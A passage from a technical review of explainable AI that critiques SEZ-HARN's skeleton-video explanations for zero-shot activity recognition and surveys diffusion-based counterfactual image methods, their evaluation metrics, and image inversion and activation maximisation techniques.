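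A trained network will not reach this optimum exactly. A stronger arm swing may shift $f$ slightly, and the skeleton with it, but nothing in training makes the decoder move the skeleton's arm to match rather than, say, lower a knee. If the program kept the same random video for each window throughout training, the network might also memorise some of the pairings, but those pairings would be useless for a new wearer.

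If the derivation is correct, skeletons for different people doing the same activity should be nearly identical, and any remaining differences should not correlate with differences in how those people moved. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but researchers could make it with the code that De Silva and colleagues released.

So the skeleton can show which seen activity the embedding resembles, but not which part of the signal, such as the tilt of the wrist, produced the resemblance.

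Kundu and colleagues describe the output as an instance-specific visualisation of motion. The decoder does produce a new video for each window, but the description suggests more individual detail than the training can supply. Ghosh's description, "per-class attribution", is closer to what the skeleton contains, although SEZ-HARN does not output attribution scores.

### Does UTD-MHAD escape the problem?

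UTD-MHAD might be an exception, because its videos come from the dataset itself. If training paired each sensor recording with the video of the same performance, the target would depend on how the wearer moved as well as on the activity. The decoder could then learn that certain readings go with a higher knee or a shorter step.

However, the paper describes the same random choice of video for every dataset and mentions no special pairing for UTD-MHAD. A random draw would occasionally select the wearer's own video, but every recording of the activity would be equally likely to be chosen, whatever the sensor readings were. So unless the code differs from the description, the target video in UTD-MHAD is independent of the signal once the class is fixed, as in the other datasets.

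Recovering the wearer's movement is a separate research problem. Shin, Li and Halilaj, for instance, trained a network called IMUNet to estimate human movement from inertial data. Such a network might give the carer a better picture of what the man did, but it would not explain an activity classifier, because an accurate reconstruction of his leg movements would be the same whether the classifier had relied on the legs or on the wrist.

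### Resemblance as the explanation

De Silva and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the complaint that the skeleton does not depict the wearer. They argue that an explanation of zero-shot recognition should show how the system transferred knowledge from seen activities to an unseen one. For stair climbing, they expect the skeleton to resemble a seen activity from the same broad group, such as walking. On this view, the user wants to know how the system could recognise stair climbing without any recordings of it, and the answer is that the sensor readings resembled those of an activity it was trained on.

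Their measurements of the encoder support part of this account. In one test on PAMAP2, they averaged the embeddings for each activity and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The unseen activity "ascending stairs" was closest to related activities, with a similarity of 1.0 to "descending stairs", 0.9 to "walking" and 0.7 to "Nordic walking", compared with 0.5 to "sitting" and 0.2 to "lying".

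The same figures show how the explanation could mislead the carer. The decoder had no videos of people climbing, so under the label "ascending stairs" it would probably produce a video of someone walking or coming downstairs. A carer who understood the system could take this to mean that the readings were similar to those for coming downstairs. A carer who did not might conclude that the man was coming down, or that the system had made a mistake.

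Resemblance to another activity also does not fully explain the decision. SEZ-HARN outputs "ascending stairs" because $f$ matches the class vector for ascending stairs better than the other class vectors. The similarity to descending stairs helps explain how the encoder could produce a suitable $f$, but SEZ-HARN did not select the label by that comparison. If both stair activities were unseen, the skeleton might show ordinary walking in either case and leave the choice between up and down unexplained.

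If the aim is to show which activities the readings resemble, a sentence could do so more exactly than a skeleton video. The program can apply its matching formula to the seen classes and report that the readings were closest to descending stairs, followed by walking. This ranking would come straight from the embedding, without a decoder that might distort it. The video may still be more intelligible, since people may find a movement easier to grasp than a ranking.

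Since SEZ-HARN, work on explainable zero-shot recognition has favoured explanations in language. *ZARA* (2025) presents a system of language-model agents that recognises activities from raw motion data and explains its decisions, without generating movement. In their 2026 review, Kundu and colleagues name no successor to SEZ-HARN that explains an activity label with synthesised motion. De Silva and colleagues list as future work a better way to highlight the motion patterns that influence decisions. The SEZ-HARN manuscript carries the name of the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, but no published version seems to have followed, and Ghosh still cited the preprint in 2026.

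### Does the skeleton match the label?

To test whether the skeletons show the expected resemblance, De Silva and colleagues compared each one with the skeleton videos of seen activities. They used dynamic time warping (DTW), which can match movements performed at different speeds. It pairs the frames of two sequences in order, but one frame can pair with several. Suppose one knee rises through heights of 0, 10 and 20 cm, and another pauses at the start, giving heights of 0, 0, 10 and 20 cm. DTW pairs the first frame of the shorter sequence with the first two of the longer one, so the distance between the sequences is zero.

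The algorithm finds the cheapest pairing by building up the cost one frame at a time:

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\, D(i,j-1),\, D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Here $c(i,j)$ is the difference between frame $i$ of one sequence and frame $j$ of the other. De Silva and colleagues measure it with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the joints usually vary together. The matching seen class is the seen activity whose video has the smallest DTW distance to the generated skeleton.

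They then check whether the matching class belongs to the right super-class, a broad group such as "walking" or "house chores". Target Super-class Alignment (TSA) is the percentage of correctly classified windows whose matching class falls in the true activity's group. Predicted Super-class Alignment (PSA) is the percentage of misclassified windows whose matching class falls in the predicted activity's group. Overall Alignment (OA) is calculated like PSA, but over all windows.

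| Measure | PAMAP2 | DaLiAc | MHEALTH | UTD-MHAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA (%) | 87.8 | 95.8 | 92.3 | 57.1 |
| PSA (%) | 73.3 | 50.2 | 66.6 | 31.4 |
| OA (%) | 80.3 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 44.4 |
| Mean DTW distance | 5.77 | 4.34 | 5.93 | 8.4 |

On the first three datasets, a correct label usually comes with a skeleton from the right group. Agreement is weaker for incorrect labels, and the overall score (OA) can hide this. DaLiAc has an OA of 90.4, although the skeleton matches the predicted group in only about half of the errors. If OA is a weighted average of the other two scores over the same windows, the classifier must have labeled about 88% of DaLiAc's windows correctly, so the errors have little effect on OA.

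The same calculation on UTD-MHAD's three scores implies that about 51% of the labels were correct, but the reported accuracy is 32.52%. The paper does not explain the gap, which might come from activities having different numbers of windows or from the way De Silva and colleagues averaged over several tests.

The paper does not report chance levels for the alignment scores. PAMAP2's 18 activities fall into five groups of three or four, so a class chosen at random would land in a given group about a fifth of the time. Both 87.8% and 73.3% are far above that. The paper does not list the groups for DaLiAc. If one group contained most of the DaLiAc test windows, a decoder that always produced a movement from that group could score well without using the embedding.

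A high alignment score also does not show that the skeleton depends on anything beyond the label. A program that received only the label and played a stock video of a seen activity from the same group would score 100% on all three measures, and its videos would be tied to the label. The scores therefore measure whether the skeleton agrees with the label, not whether it reflects the recognition process.

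Even when the skeleton and the label agree, they agree only on the group of activities. If the classifier mistakes walking for Nordic walking, which is in the same group, a walking skeleton counts as a match, although it may resemble the true activity more than the predicted one. A skeleton and label from different groups could serve as a warning to the carer, but De Silva and colleagues did not test whether such mismatches could predict errors. Their user study tested whether viewers could name the group from the skeleton.

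### What the realism score measures

De Silva and colleagues call a skeleton realistic if its joints move smoothly and in the way that real bodies move. They measure this with the discrete Fréchet distance between the generated skeleton and the video of its matching seen class. The usual illustration is a person walking along one path with a dog on another. Both may pause, but neither may go back. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets them both finish:

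$$d_F(P,Q) = \min_{\text{pairings}}\ \max_{(i,j)}\ \lVert p_i - q_j \rVert.$$

The minimum is over all pairings that keep the two sequences in order. DTW adds up the differences along the whole movement, whereas the Fréchet distance depends only on the worst pair of frames. A skeleton that walks perfectly except for one frame in which an arm jumps across the screen will therefore have a large Fréchet distance. The formula printed in the paper allows any permutation of the frames. Taken literally, it would give a perfect score to a movement played backwards, which would be a serious flaw for distinguishing walking upstairs from walking downstairs.

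The mean distance was 0.359 on DaLiAc, 0.445 on PAMAP2 and 0.507 on MHEALTH. On UTD-MHAD it was 7.971, with a standard deviation of 9.965. Since a distance cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that some skeletons were very far from their reference videos. De Silva and colleagues attribute this to the small number of samples per activity and to videos in which the main parts of the body move little.

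The paper describes the three low values as highly realistic but gives no comparison to put them in context. The distance between recordings of two real people doing the same activity would be a useful comparison. If two real walks were typically 0.4 apart, a generated walk at 0.445 would be about as close to a real one as real walks are to each other. If they were typically 0.05 apart, the generated walk would look much less convincing.

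A more basic problem is that the reference is a training video. A decoder that copied the video exactly would get zero, the best possible score, while an accurate reconstruction of the man's limp would score worse because nobody in the videos limped. De Silva and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they suggest that the distance on UTD-MHAD was high because the decoder generated novel movements.

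## Generating altered images that change a classifier's decision

A counterfactual image explains an image classifier's decision by showing an altered version of the photograph. It is easy to test, because the same classifier can be run on the altered image to see whether the label stays the same. A GeXSe scene or a SEZ-HARN skeleton can't be fed back to the sensor classifier in this way. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, for example, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) altered a photograph of mashed potato to show guacamole and left the bowl unchanged.

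They set three requirements for the altered image. The classifier must assign it to the target class with high probability, it must look natural, and it must differ from the original no more than necessary. A program can easily change the label with a small alteration from which a person learns nothing.

### Invisible changes that flip the label

The most direct method is to search for the image pixel by pixel. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, give the standard formulation:

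$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'}\ \lambda_c\,L(f(x'), y) + \lambda_d\,d(x', x).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the target class. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier assigns $x'$ to $y$, $d$ is the distance between the two images, and the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_d$ set the balance between $L$ and $d$. The program starts from the original image. It then repeatedly computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the total and adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower it.

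On an ordinary classifier, this usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original to a person but gets a different label. The reason is the sheer number of pixels. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose the score for "smiling" depends on each of them only weakly, so that moving one number across its full range would change the score by 0.01 on average. If the program moves every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and always in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

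$$196{,}608 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 7.7.$$

A score of −3, which means a 5% probability of "smiling", becomes 4.7, which means 99%. Nobody could see the difference.

Restricting the search to the output of a generative model does not guarantee meaningful changes. Farid and colleagues searched the compressed space of an image autoencoder, a network that shrinks pictures and restores them, and still got only imperceptible changes. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, trained a generator with a penalty for departing from the original photograph, and it learned to flip the label by adding invisible noise. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, add that a classifier's output can fluctuate erratically even among realistic images. A search for the smallest change therefore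 tends to find one of these fluctuations rather than the features the classifier relies on more generally.

### Steering a generator with the classifier

Chang and colleagues' 2018 method used a generator to fill removed regions of a photograph, because a grey patch would have looked unlike the classifier's training photographs. The classifier had no influence on what the generator drew, so the generator might well replace a smiling mouth with another smile.

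Classifier guidance, the steering formula behind the score tie, gives the classifier that influence. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which states that the probability of a noisy image $x_t$ given a class $y$ is proportional to $p(x_t)\,p(y \mid x_t)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the sum of $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$, the generative prior, and $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$, the only term that contains the classifier. The strength $s$ multiplies the classifier's term. With $s = 1$ the formula is exactly Bayes' rule, and other values produce images with probability roughly proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$.

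Suppose the prior makes image A 100 times more likely than image B, while the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. At $s = 1$, guidance makes A more likely than B by $100 \times 0.6/0.9 \approx 67$ to 1. At $s = 12$, the classifier contributes a factor of $(0.9/0.6)^{12} \approx 130$ in favour of B, which is just enough to outweigh the prior. The classifier has no influence at $s = 0$. As $s$ grows without limit, the prior's influence vanishes and the method becomes the pixel search again, with the same adversarial examples.

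Guidance also requires a classifier that can handle noisy images. To avoid switching to a different network, Augustin and colleagues give the original classifier an estimate of the clean image,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ decreases from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. So even the classifier's own term depends on the diffusion model, because the classifier reacts to the diffusion model's guess at the picture.

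Augustin and colleagues keep the altered image close to the original photograph by penalizing distance from it. They also start from the original with noise added up to step 100 of 200, rather than from pure noise, which preserves the broad layout.

Other methods obtain the clean image differently. DiME, an early diffusion method, completes the denoising at every step before applying the classifier. According to Farid and colleagues, its computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 200 steps would need about 20,000 passes through the diffusion model. FastDiME uses the quick estimate instead. ACE starts from the adversarial attack, but it first adds noise to the image and removes it, then computes the classifier's gradient through both steps. This filters out much of what the diffusion model would treat as noise. Finally, ACE restores the original pixels in parts of the image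 to keep the change small.

### A second classifier in the loop

For ordinary classifiers, a clean estimate is not enough to produce visible changes. When Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion with a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, the pictures hardly changed. A photograph of a ladybird looked almost the same, yet the classifier gave it a 99% probability of being a weevil.

Their method, DVCE, therefore brings in an adversarially robust classifier, one that developers have trained to resist adversarial examples. The gradients of such a classifier point towards visible features, such as stripes or fur. At each step DVCE computes two gradients, one from the classifier under study and one from the robust classifier. If the angle between them is more than 30°, DVCE moves the robust gradient to the nearest direction that lies within 30° of the other. Let $v$ be the gradient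 of the classifier under study, scaled to length 1, and let $w_\perp$ be the part of the robust gradient at right angles to $v$, also scaled to length 1. The resulting direction is

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, v + \sin 30^\circ\, w_\perp \approx 0.87\,v + 0.5\,w_\perp.$$

In theory, the classifier under study dominates, and a small enough step along $u$ will always raise its probability for the target class. But Farid and colleagues found that this classifier had little effect on how the images looked. They measured the angle between the gradients while generating 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in about 98% of cases, so the robust classifier contributes at nearly every step. Such large angles are unsurprising, since two random directions in a space of 196,608 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In the examples they show, removing the classifier under study made only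 a marginal difference.

This is probably because $v$ consists mostly of the faint noise that makes up an ordinary classifier's gradient, so its weight of 0.87 hardly shows in the picture, while $w_\perp$ contains the shapes and colours. If so, a viewer who sees stripes appear is learning mainly what the robust classifier associates with the target class. Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model that did not use class labels so that every class-specific feature would come from the classifier under study, but the robust classifier is a second source of such features. Their numerical comparison with other methods does not reveal this problem, because the classifier under study there was itself robust and DVCE did not need a second one.

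Farid and colleagues' own method, LDCE, uses the diffusion model as a filter instead of the robust classifier. A diffusion model that accepts captions contains an implicit classifier, because the difference between its noise estimates with and without the caption "horse" shows which changes would make the picture look more like a horse. In each patch of the image, LDCE compares this difference with the gradient of the classifier under study and sets that gradient to zero if the angle between the two is too large.

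Every change that survives the filter follows the classifier's gradient, which is an improvement on DVCE, but the diffusion model determines where changes may happen. If a classifier recognises horses partly by a photographer's watermark in the corner, and the diffusion model doesn't associate watermarks with horses, the filter will tend to remove the gradient that would have revealed the shortcut.

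### Limiting what may change

Another way to control the generator is to restrict its edits to selected regions of the image, as RCSB (ICLR 2025) does. If only the mouth can change and the label flips, then something about the mouth was enough to flip it, and the viewer isn't confused by unrelated changes to the hair. However, the choice of region partly determines the explanation, because an edit confined to the mouth cannot show that the classifier also responds to the background.

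*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier to select the region it changes. It adds a fixed amount of noise to the photograph, then refines the result in up to 15 rounds, stopping once the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.85. In each round it finds the pixels to which the target score is most sensitive (5% of them for a smile) and keeps only the largest connected patch, slightly enlarged. The classifier's gradient steers the changes inside the patch, and a generator turns the noisy version into a clean picture. FiRe copies everything outside the patch from the original, so the prior cannot redraw the background. However, a patch of about 5% of the pixels cannot show that the classifier responds to something spread across the whole picture, such as its overall brightness.

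DiffEx, presented at CVPR 2025, edits images using text. Each phrase describes a change, such as adding glasses, and the classifier's response shows whether the change matters. Bender and colleagues noted in 2025 that DiffEx does not use the classifier's gradient, so it has no direct way to produce an adversarial pattern, though they also found that such methods score worse on the usual metrics. The edits are easy to interpret because each starts as a phrase, but DiffEx will miss any feature that no phrase in its list describes. The image generator may also change other things when it adds the glasses.

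*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the phrases with directions in the embedding of a large pretrained image network. Its system, DiDAE, moves the embedding along one direction, as far as real images go, and decodes the result into a picture. It uses no gradients and runs up to 2,000 times faster than the best gradient-based method. In one test, it found that a classifier of railway cars labelled pictures of empty track "freight car", a shortcut that nobody had reported.

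In DiDAE's experiments, many edits to embeddings that were predicted to flip the classifier's label also failed to do so once decoded into images. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers arranged the training data so that the classifier would rely on jets of water. A simplified linear copy of the classifier predicted that 444 edits along the water-jet direction would flip the label. After decoding, 109 of them flipped the real classifier, and in 92 of those the image also changed measurably in the intended direction. Another direction, which automatic naming software called "hertfordshire", went from 309 predicted flips to 4 confirmed ones. Some of these failures may be due to the linear copy, but a decoder that fails to draw the change would have the same effect.

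Chowdhury and colleagues work in the embedding of the classifier under study itself. If $w$ is the difference between the final-layer weights for the target class and the original class, and $b$ is the difference between the biases, the boundary between the two classes is the set of embeddings where $w \cdot z + b = 0$. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary as a mirror and moves the original embedding $z$ straight towards its reflection:

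$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w \cdot z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

At $k = 0.5$ the embedding $z_k$ lies on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ it reaches the reflection, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. (The formula printed in the paper omits one division by the length of $w$.) Mirror-CFE moves only along $w$, so it avoids all the directions in the embedding that don't affect the decision. A separately trained generator then turns $z_k$ into a picture, and its training determines what a step along $w$ looks like.

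### Counterfactual videos

*LD-ViCE* (2025) generates counterfactuals for video action classifiers. It uses latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the clip and so takes less computation than searching through every pixel of every frame. As with photographs, the prior keeps the clip realistic while the classifier steers it towards another label. For a clip of a man climbing stairs, that label might be "walking".

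If a program edited each frame of a video separately, small differences between frames would make the picture flicker. An action classifier might respond to the flicker as movement and change its label because of this flaw in the edited video. The prior must therefore cover movement as well as appearance, which also allows it to introduce more changes. To produce "walking", the generator might flatten the stairs, lower the man's knees and slow his steps together, although the classifier may have responded only to the stairs.

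For the carer, a program would have to alter the accelerations until the label became "walking", and a generator would then have to turn the altered readings into a video. She could watch the video, but the new label would confirm only that the altered readings changed the classifier's decision, not that the video represented them accurately.

### A smile classifier that also responds to light

When an altered image flips the classifier's label, the flip doesn't show which of the visible changes mattered or whether the image leaves out something else the classifier responds to.

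Take a classifier that sorts portraits into "smiling" and "not smiling". Let $m$ be the curve of the mouth and $l$ the brightness of the light on the face, both between 0 and 1. The classifier computes the score

$$4m + 3l - 3.5$$

and outputs "smiling" when the score is positive. A portrait of a woman with a full smile in good light has $m = 1$ and $l = 0.8$. Her score is 2.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

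If changes to the mouth and the light are weighted equally, the nearest portrait on the boundary has $m \approx 0.54$ and $l \approx 0.45$. It shows half a smile in dimmer light, so it reveals both features the classifier responds to.

If we add a generator trained only on photographs from well-lit studios, its prior pulls the brightness back to 0.8, so the label can flip only when $m$ falls below $(3.5 - 2.4)/4 \approx 0.28$. The viewer sees a smile fade in steady light and concludes that the classifier relies on the mouth. The classifier also responds to brightness, but the prior has suppressed that change.

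The same generator can also add changes that have no effect on the classifier's score. If people who weren't smiling in the training photographs often had lowered eyebrows, the generator may lower the woman's eyebrows as it closes her mouth. The lowered eyebrows do not affect the score, but the viewer sees an angry face and may conclude that the score depends on the whole expression.

The label flips in both cases. To find unnecessary additions, one can undo the changes one at a time and rerun the classifier. Restoring the eyebrows doesn't change the score, while restoring the mouth brings it back to 2.9. This procedure cannot find the missing light, because the artefact contains no change in the light to undo. Someone would have to suspect the lighting and test it directly. With a full smile and no light, the score is 0.5, so the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.62. A search that counted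 only flips would miss this large effect, because the label is still "smiling".

Bender and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 with a classifier for blond hair that also relied on the person's sex. When an edit changed only the hair or only the sex, the other cue still pointed to the original label, and the label flipped about half the time. An image that isolates one cue can therefore fail the flip test, while one that mixes the two can pass.

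Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know part of the correct explanation in advance. Without a planted shortcut, it's harder to tell what an odd image means. For example, SCE, a method that Bender and colleagues proposed in 2025, changed a classifier's decision from smiling to non-smiling by drawing a black outline around the face and leaving the smile untouched. The classifier may rely on the contrast around a face, or the outline may be a visible version of an adversarial pattern.

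### What the usual scores reward

The simplest score for a method is its flip rate, the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the altered image the target label. The leading methods now have similar flip rates, so this score no longer distinguishes them. On the smile task with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, Zeng and colleagues report 97.2% for DiME, 97.6% for a version of ACE, 99.8% for RCSB and 100% for FiRe.

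To measure realism, researchers usually compute the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network converts two sets of images into embeddings, and the score compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of each set:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

On the smile task, FiRe has an FID of 0.69, ACE 1.27, RCSB 2.98 and DiME 3.17, where lower is better. But FiRe copies most of each picture from the original, and Augustin and colleagues point out that a method can get a low FID by changing almost nothing. Bender and colleagues left FID out of their 2026 paper because it evaluates a set of images rather than a single explanation.

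Sparsity scores reward images that change few features. In the 2025 paper, a separate network rates each face on CelebA's 40 attributes, such as "blond hair" and "eyeglasses", before and after the edit. If $\Delta$ is the list of differences, then

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|},$$

where the average leaves out the largest difference. With differences of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 the score is about 0.83. Lighting is not among the 40 attributes, so an edit that changed the light could still score well unless the change also affected the rating of some other attribute.

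An ordinary adversarial example would do very well on flip rate and FID. For this reason, Bender and colleagues introduced the non-adversarial rate in 2025. They train a surrogate, a new network with different random starting weights that learns to imitate the outputs of the classifier under study. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip the surrogate:

$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{flips of both classifiers}}{\text{flips of the classifier under study}}.$$

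An invisible pattern that exploits the exact weights of one network should usually fail on another. Bender and colleagues tested four methods on a smile classifier, and then on one trained on photographs in which a copyright tag in the corner tended to appear with smiles. The table gives their results in percent. The last column multiplies the two rates for the tagged photographs to give the share of all attempts that changed both networks' decisions.

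| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: NA | Smile with tag: flip rate | Smile with tag: NA | Smile with tag: both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0 | 98.0 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19 |
| DiME | 100.0 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11 |
| FastDiME | 100.0 | 78.0 | 57.5 | 14.8 | 9 |
| SCE | 81.0 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94 |

On the tagged photographs, DiME flipped the label in 88.5% of attempts, but only about one flip in eight also worked on the surrogate. DiME would have ranked second among the methods on flip rate alone.

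SCE's lead should be discounted somewhat, because this kind of test clearly gives it an advantage. To avoid adversarial patterns, SCE searches on a smoother imitation of the classifier, and the test then checks its images on another imitation, although the two are separate networks. Retraining provides better evidence for SCE. When Bender and colleagues used the counterfactual images to correct the classifier, SCE's images removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors on photographs without the misleading correlation, compared with 37.8% for ACE's and 3.0% for DiME's.

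The 2026 paper also reports non-adversarial rates for classifiers deliberately trained on misleading data. In the training photographs for the blond-hair classifier, sex predicted hair colour in 98% of cases. SCE scored 96.5%, DiDAE 82.7%, FastDiME 28.5% and DiME 19.9%. For a classifier of tumour tissue that could rely on differences between hospitals, SCE scored 78.9%, DiDAE 61.7%, DiME 53.2%, FastDiME 38.4% and ACE 33.6%. The figures for SCE, DiME and ACE each come from a single run. None of these rates is comparable with those in the table, because the classifiers differ. Zeng and colleagues report no non-adversarial rate for FiRe, so it is unknown how many of its flips would pass the test.

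### Must a faithful change work on another classifier?

Bender and colleagues use the non-adversarial rate to measure fidelity, their term for faithfulness. A serious objection is that an explanation should reflect how one particular classifier recognizes images, which may include quirks that no other classifier shares. If a faint pattern of pixels changes that classifier's decision from "smiling" to "not smiling", an image containing the pattern shows something true about the classifier, but it still counts as a failure if the surrogate's decision doesn't change.

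The objection is somewhat weaker than it seems, because the surrogate learns from the outputs of the classifier under study. If brighter light raises the probability of "smiling" across thousands of training photographs, the surrogate has to reproduce that effect to imitate the outputs well. It can still miss behaviour that the training photographs never brought out, and some of that behaviour may be important. Suppose the copyright tag appeared with nearly every smile and never without one. One network could rely on the tag and another on the mouth, and their outputs on the training photographs would be almost identical. An image that removed only the tag would be a faithful explanation of the first network but would fail on the second.

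The usual reply is that changes people cannot see do not explain anything. The carer, or a doctor looking at a scan, learns nothing from two pictures that look the same, even if the second one does change the classifier's decision. Bender and colleagues (2025) make a related point, warning that images barely distinguishable from the originals could mislead people about the model.

This is a good reason to discard invisible changes, but it concerns intelligibility, not faithfulness. It is also no reason to discard a visible change that works on only one classifier. If removing a tag changes the decision of the classifier under study but not the surrogate's, the developer has probably found a peculiarity worth knowing about in the network that is about to go into use.

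The non-adversarial rate can also be too high, because some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. They think this happened with SCE, which painted masks and textures on faces that no longer looked like photographs of people. On the blond-hair task, SCE had a higher non-adversarial rate than DiDAE (96.5% against 82.7%), but retraining on its images removed fewer of the classifier's errors (23.4% against 35.5%). Both systems come from the same research group, which gives the criticism of SCE some credibility, although the group was also presenting DiDAE as the improvement.

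A low non-adversarial rate is strong evidence that a method is producing adversarial examples if the changes are also too faint to see. If the changes are visible, a failure to transfer is better treated as a reason to investigate further. The developer can make the same change by hand in other photographs, for instance by removing the tag or dimming the light, and check whether the classifier under study responds each time.

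## Reconstructing images from a network's internal activations

A counterfactual image shows how a classifier's output responds to a change. To study what happens inside a network, researchers generate images in two other ways. In inversion, they search for an image that would produce a given embedding. In activation maximisation, they search for an image that makes one unit of the network, such as a neuron or a channel of a convolutional layer, respond as strongly as possible. SEZ-HARN's decoder resembles inversion in that it turns an embedding into something people can look at, so earlier work with images helps show what such a decoder can reveal.

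### Working back from an embedding

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treat inversion as a search. If $\Phi(x)$ is the embedding of an image $x$ and $\Phi_0$ is the embedding to invert, the program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to find

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\ \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

The first term is small when the embeddings match. The regulariser $R$ penalises images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without $R$, the search could end at any of the many images that share the embedding, including unnatural ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi's regulariser keeps pixel values within a normal range and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. At one setting the reconstructions had isolated spikes, and at another the spikes disappeared but the edges looked washed out. The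 network was the same both times, so the regulariser caused the difference.

They also inverted the 1,000 class scores that a network computed for one photograph and got five different pictures, all of which gave practically the same scores.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder $f$ to do the inversion in a single pass. Training minimises the average squared error between each photograph and its reconstruction,

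$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(\Phi(x)) \rVert^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad f^*(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0\,].$$

The best possible output is the average of all natural images with that embedding, weighted by their probability. This method has no separate regulariser, because the decoder learns from its training photographs what images usually look like.

The decoder can add information that the embedding lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed three older image descriptors from greyscale pictures, so the descriptors contained no colour, but the decoder still produced colour images from them. Grass, trees, sky and sea often came out in the right colours. Other areas came out grey, or occasionally in the wrong colour.

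A reconstruction can also omit information that the embedding contains. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search method, applied to the higher layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, produced fairly sharp pictures but lost the original colours and positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder produced blurrier pictures from the same layers but kept the colours and rough positions. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed a red apple to green and to blue, the decoder recovered each colour even from the class scores. Apples are not normally blue, so the decoder could hardly have inferred that colour from the object alone, and the scores must have carried it. The search method missed the colour, probably because it compares embeddings, which may change little with colour, whereas the decoder's training penalises every wrong pixel.

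### Finding what excites a unit

In a follow-up, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, put inversion and activation maximisation into one framework. For activation maximisation, the unit's response $h(x)$ replaces the match between embeddings:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ h(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

With a weak regulariser, the result is usually an unrecognisable pattern. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, therefore had a generator $G$ draw the image and searched for the best input code $c$:

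$$c^* = \arg\max_c\ h(G(c)) - \lambda \lVert c \rVert.$$

They used a generator trained to reconstruct photographs from the embeddings of one network, CaffeNet, and to make the results hard to distinguish from real photographs. The penalty on $c$ has a very small weight ($\lambda = 0.005$). Most of the regularisation comes from the generator, because the search can return only images the generator can produce.

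The resulting pictures of candles, lipsticks and table lamps look almost real. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognisable its picture was.

They tested whether the pictures showed the neurons' preferences or only the generator's. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For one network they cut each altered photograph into quarters and shuffled them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the image. The same generator then produced shuffled, miscoloured or blurred pictures for the neurons that had learned from such photographs. This is good evidence that a network can still influence the pictures despite a strong prior, at least when the differences are large and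 the generator can draw them. However, the generator drew faces badly for every neuron, and image quality tended to fall as the network's design differed more from CaffeNet's.

Nguyen and colleagues also generated a 160-frame video for each output of a network that recognises 101 human activities from video. The transitions between frames were not smooth, which suggested that the network did not use their order. To test this, they shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification hardly changed.

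### Diffusion models as the prior

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, replaced the generator with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text. They run it with a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, so the finished image depends only on the starting noise $z_T$ and on two conditions at each step $t$: an encoded caption $C_t$ and a stand-in for an empty caption, $\varnothing_t$. The program searches over all of these:

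$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} -L\big(x(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\big).$$

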